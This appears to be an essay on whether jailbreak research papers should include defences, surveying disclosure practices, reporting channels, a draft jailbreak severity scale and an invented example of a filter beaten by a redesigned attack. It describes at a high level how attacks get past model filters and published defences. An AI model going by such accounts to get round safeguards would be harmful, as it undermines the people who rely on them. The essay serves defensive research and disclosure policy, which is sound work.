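Researchers who publish an attack should tell defenders what they can about stopping it, but requiring every attack paper to include a working defence would probably backfire. The rule would hold back the publication of flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix, and it would encourage researchers to add weak defences just to satisfy reviewers. Requiring an account of mitigation would be more reasonable, and researchers could meet that requirement by reporting that the obvious remedies failed.

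### The case for requiring a remedy

Publication can help attackers at once, while defenders need time to respond. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. Defenders move more slowly because they also have alerts to check, incidents to handle and systems to maintain.

This argument carries over best to jailbreak papers that release working code or prompts. Anyone can run published code the same day, but rebuilding the UK AI Security Institute's attack from its paper would take substantial research.

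Another argument is that the researchers know the weakness best. They already have the attack running, so testing one more defence takes them much less work than it would take another team. But they often know little about the product they attacked. A university group can't see a company's classifiers or measure how a new filter would affect the company's users. Readers can reasonably expect such a group to diagnose the failure and try a remedy on a small scale, but not to deliver a defence that is ready for use.

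Lent and colleagues ask researchers to provide viable defences for the most vulnerable scenarios. Happe and Cito (2025) ask for less in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*. They recommend including mitigations or advice on detection "if feasible". They reviewed papers on 15 systems that use language models to break into computers. Thirteen discussed ethics, but only three gave concrete advice on detection or suggested remedies. The sample is small and comes from a related field, but it suggests that requiring researchers to discuss ethics won't necessarily lead them to discuss defences.

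### The case against

An attack paper that finds a flaw is useful even if it proposes no fix. Developers relying on circuit breakers, for example, needed to know that a stronger attack had succeeded against them on every HarmBench request.

A requirement to propose remedies would also be hardest to meet for some of the worst flaws. In Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, described below, the lack of a near-term mitigation counts towards a higher severity rating. A conference that rejected papers without remedies would therefore turn away some of the most important warnings. Researchers may have good reason to delay publishing such a flaw, but that is an argument for telling developers first, not for requiring a remedy.

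Attacks also serve as tests. GCG gave defence researchers a common standard, and R2D2 used the attack for training. This is a good argument for GCG, but a weaker one for the many papers that improve on it slightly, because most researchers still test against the original.

The last objection is that a hasty patch gives false assurance. According to Schwinn and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past more than 50 published defences against adversarial inputs, all from leading machine learning conferences. Attack researchers who had to add a defence shortly before a deadline would probably produce more defences that fail. But this objection applies only to poorly tested remedies. Researchers can avoid giving false assurance by attacking their own remedy and reporting how often the attacks succeed.

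### Rando's case against incremental jailbreaks

Javier Rando, a security researcher, instead complains that too many attack papers take models already known to be vulnerable to one method and show that a variation succeeds 5% more often. In a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine learning conference, Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition over ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

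Rando thinks researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Good reasons would include breaking a model or defence that people claim is robust, provided the requests violate the policy that the model was trained to follow, and studying a new kind of system, such as an agent or a model that handles images as well as text. Another role-play scenario would not count. Neither would a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

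None of these conditions involves a defence, so adding a defence to an incremental attack would not make it pass Rando's test, and a new kind of failure would pass even if no defence were known.

Rando's post also records three objections from colleagues:

- **Researchers are poor judges of their own work, so reviewers should help.** Rando agrees, and recommends talking to outsiders while planning a project, but thinks posts like this one can still prompt researchers to reflect.
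- **Incremental work builds a community and may lead to breakthroughs.** Rando largely agrees, but would prefer people to work on problems where their efforts are more likely to make a difference.
- **Models are becoming more robust.** Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which are also harder to evaluate. Rando adds that people have broken every system in some way.

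More recent evidence mostly supports Rando's reply to the third objection. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests in 2026, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

Rando's standard seems too strict about efficiency, though. An attack that needs far fewer queries, as Red-TTT does, can matter to providers that rely on monitoring even if it reveals no new weakness.

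### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Researchers could test remedies more reliably if the problems were simpler. Schwinn and colleagues want academic groups to work on narrow, measurable problems that other groups can reproduce. For example, they suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, because slurs are much easier to detect than harmful content in general.

They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. This would help with a basic problem in testing defences. When an attack on an ordinary model fails, either no working prompt exists or the search missed it. With the hidden input, researchers know that a working prompt exists. If $s^*$ is that input, $\hat s$ is the best prompt the search found and $\mathcal{L}$ is the attacker's loss, they can calculate

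$$\Delta=\mathcal{L}(\hat s)-\mathcal{L}(s^*)$$

A large $\Delta$ means the search missed a solution. If researchers then add a defence and the attack's success rate falls, they can check whether $s^*$ still works. If it does, the defence has made the weakness harder to find without removing it.

Schwinn and colleagues prefer open models for this work. For research on closed models, they suggest companies offer access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. They also want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks without public code. That would make results easier to reproduce, but it conflicts with the UK institute's decision to withhold code that could help attackers.

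The paper acknowledges several objections to its position. Real attackers have to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model, so success on a simplified problem could create a false sense of security. People found without automated attacks that past-tense questions get past many models. Models may also improve so quickly that results from small problems become obsolete.

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outside researchers would be unlikely to break large numbers of language model defences, as they had with defences for image classifiers, because testing cost too much. Nasr and colleagues' results eight months later suggest otherwise, but cost may still be a serious obstacle for groups without ties to a leading AI company.

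### How computer security handles disclosure

People who call for better jailbreak papers often point to computer security, where researchers have argued about disclosure for decades. Software vendors can abuse coordinated disclosure by stalling, so many researchers set a deadline. Happe and Cito describe the policy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. The team gives vendors 90 days to release a fix, then waits another 30 before publishing. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

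Some researchers publish without telling the vendor first, a practice known as full disclosure. It arose in the early 2000s, when vendors often delayed publication or threatened to sue.

Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor normally writes the fix, and the researcher has to report the flaw clearly and give the vendor time to respond. Computer security is therefore a good precedent for disclosure, but a much weaker one for requiring researchers to supply fixes.

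Computer security's own record is mixed. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. They found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, whereas Lent and colleagues found no such papers in their sample of 80 on language technology. The true difference may be larger, because many of the security papers had no specific vulnerability to disclose. However, 73% of the security papers didn't discuss ethics at all, compared with 51% of the language papers.

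### What conferences require

USENIX Security, one of those four conferences, required papers for 2026 to include an appendix on ethics that covered the potential harms of the research, including any that the researchers had not mitigated. It expected researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, and warned that it might reject papers that delayed disclosure without a convincing reason.

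For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It does require an appendix on code and data. Researchers may withhold material from the public if attackers could misuse it, but USENIX asks them to show it to reviewers if possible. This is a sensible compromise between reproducibility and safety, although it doesn't let other groups repeat the work.

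Under the code of ethics at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, researchers who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Reviewers are supposed to consider the code and can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. However, NeurIPS (2026) says that acceptance depends only on the main reviews.

For conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Lent and colleagues point to the ACM Code of Ethics, a general code for computing professionals, but note that it can't give exact guidance for every case.

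None of these rules appears to require a tested defence. The NeurIPS rule also assumes that the system's owner has a workable disclosure procedure, which many AI developers lack.

### Why reporting a jailbreak is difficult

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Writing in August 2026, they say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give people a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad reply but not explain how they produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

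Non-disclosure agreements are another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic both run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign an agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who sign could therefore lose the right to publish their attack and anything they learned about preventing it.

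Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only one kind of misuse.

Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks they receive, often using unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies an incentive to play down serious findings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The incentive is real, but the essay relies mainly on personal experience and doesn't measure how often companies act on it. FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, also has a professional interest in the subject.

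They propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could warn governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for severity, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year round and for many kinds of harm.
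- Share jailbreak data and mitigations with other developers regularly.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. It would set a time limit for keeping the details secret, pay researchers from a fund supported by developers, and publish statistics on how quickly developers fix problems. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

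A time limit works best when a fix is possible, and people disagree about how often jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, whereas Google says that such problems need long-term work. They may have different kinds of fix in mind. Retraining a classifier on a few examples, as in *Rapid Response*, should be possible within 90 days, but removing the weakness that lets an automated search find new jailbreaks is much harder.

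### FLARE-AI

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but a researcher currently has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that produces one standard report for several recipients. Its creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before building it. The tool has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows users only the questions that apply to their case. Developers told the researchers that they need to know a model's version as well as its name, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Attack papers should give the same details.

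An earlier proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), recommends stating how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This would help a developer distinguish a jailbreak that works on most attempts from one that works once in a thousand.

Specialists at the CERT Coordination Center review reports from users and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The FLARE-AI tool makes reporting easier, but it can't make a developer respond. It was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says the tool delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

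### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Anthropic has published an early draft of a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It followed the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, and Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four factors determine the level:

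- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same result would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. If a jailbreak does add capability, its combined scores set a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

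The framework implies that publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the highest score. Releasing a program that automates the attack would probably also raise its score for ease of weaponisation. This is a good reason to have a mitigation in place before publication.

The draft covers only cybersecurity, and the company that started it also sells one of the models it would be used to assess. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework, but they want industry and government bodies to develop it into a standard that no single company controls.

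### What a useful account contains

A defender reading about a new attack needs to know whether a remedy exists, whether it would still work against an attacker who knows about it, and whether it is practical. The table lists the information that would answer those questions.

| Part of the account | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failure | What went wrong in the model or defence, and the evidence for it | A fix for the cause may also stop variations of the attack |
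| Place to intervene | Training, prompt, activations, output or account monitoring | Different teams control each of these |
| Tested remedy | Attack success with and without it, using the same model, requests, judge and number of attempts | Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the remedy helped |
| Retest | Success and cost of an attack redesigned for the remedy | The original attack shows only what happens to people who copy it |
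| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests before and after, including requests that resemble harmful ones | A filter that blocks everything would stop every attack |
| Cost | Training, computing per request, delay and human review | A provider pays some of these costs on every request |
| Who can deploy it | The developer, a company hosting the model, or anyone with the weights | A person running a private copy can remove many defences |
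| Disclosure | Whom the researchers told, when, and what happened, or why they told nobody | Readers can judge whether developers had time to respond |

Few papers could report favourable results in every row, and reviewers shouldn't expect them to. If nothing worked, the researchers should say which remedies they tried and how each one failed. They can also describe the traces that the attack leaves. Happe and Cito compare such advice to the "indicators of compromise" that security teams publish so that others can recognise an intrusion. For an automated jailbreak, researchers usually already have the number of queries, the share that a classifier blocks and the similarity between successive prompts, all of which would help a provider design its monitoring.

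### An invented example

Suppose a team finds an automated attack on an AI service that succeeds on 80% of harmful requests. The attack works because the service's output filter reads each reply without the prompt, so the team builds a filter that reads both. The team then redesigns the attack to get past the new filter.

| Filter | Attack | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
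| Old | Original | 80% | 1% |
| New | Original | 5% | 4% |
| New | Redesigned | 40% | 4% |

If the team had stopped after the second test, it could have claimed that the new filter prevents 94% of successful attacks, but the filter prevents only half when the attacker knows about it. Even that figure assumes the redesigned attack would succeed on 80% of requests with the old filter. The team should check this, because changing an attack to avoid a filter can make it less effective against the model.

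The increase in refusals looks small, but most requests to a large service are harmless. If a service receives $N$ harmless requests and $A$ attacks, the number of extra refusals for each attack prevented is

$$\frac{N\,(r_1-r_0)}{A\,(s_0-s_1)}$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the refusal rates before and after the change, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the attack success rates. With a million harmless requests and 100 attacks, the new filter wrongly refuses an extra 30,000 requests. If all the attackers copy the original attack, it prevents 75 successes, at a cost of 400 refusals each. If they all use the redesigned attack, it prevents 40, at a cost of 750 each.

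That might be acceptable for requests about biological weapons, but probably not for a general-purpose assistant. The provider could reduce the refusals with a two-stage system like Anthropic's. If the first check selected 5% of harmless requests and the refusal rates stayed the same, the extra refusals would fall to 1,500. The real number would probably be higher, because the selected requests would look more suspicious than average.

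The team could fit its account into one paragraph. It would explain that the old filter failed because it had no access to the prompt, and that a filter that reads both the prompt and the response stops most copies of the attack but only half of the redesigned ones. The team would report the rise in refusals and the extra computation, and explain that a company hosting the model can add the filter but someone with a private copy can leave it out. It would also report when it told the affected developers and whether they had made any changes before publication.
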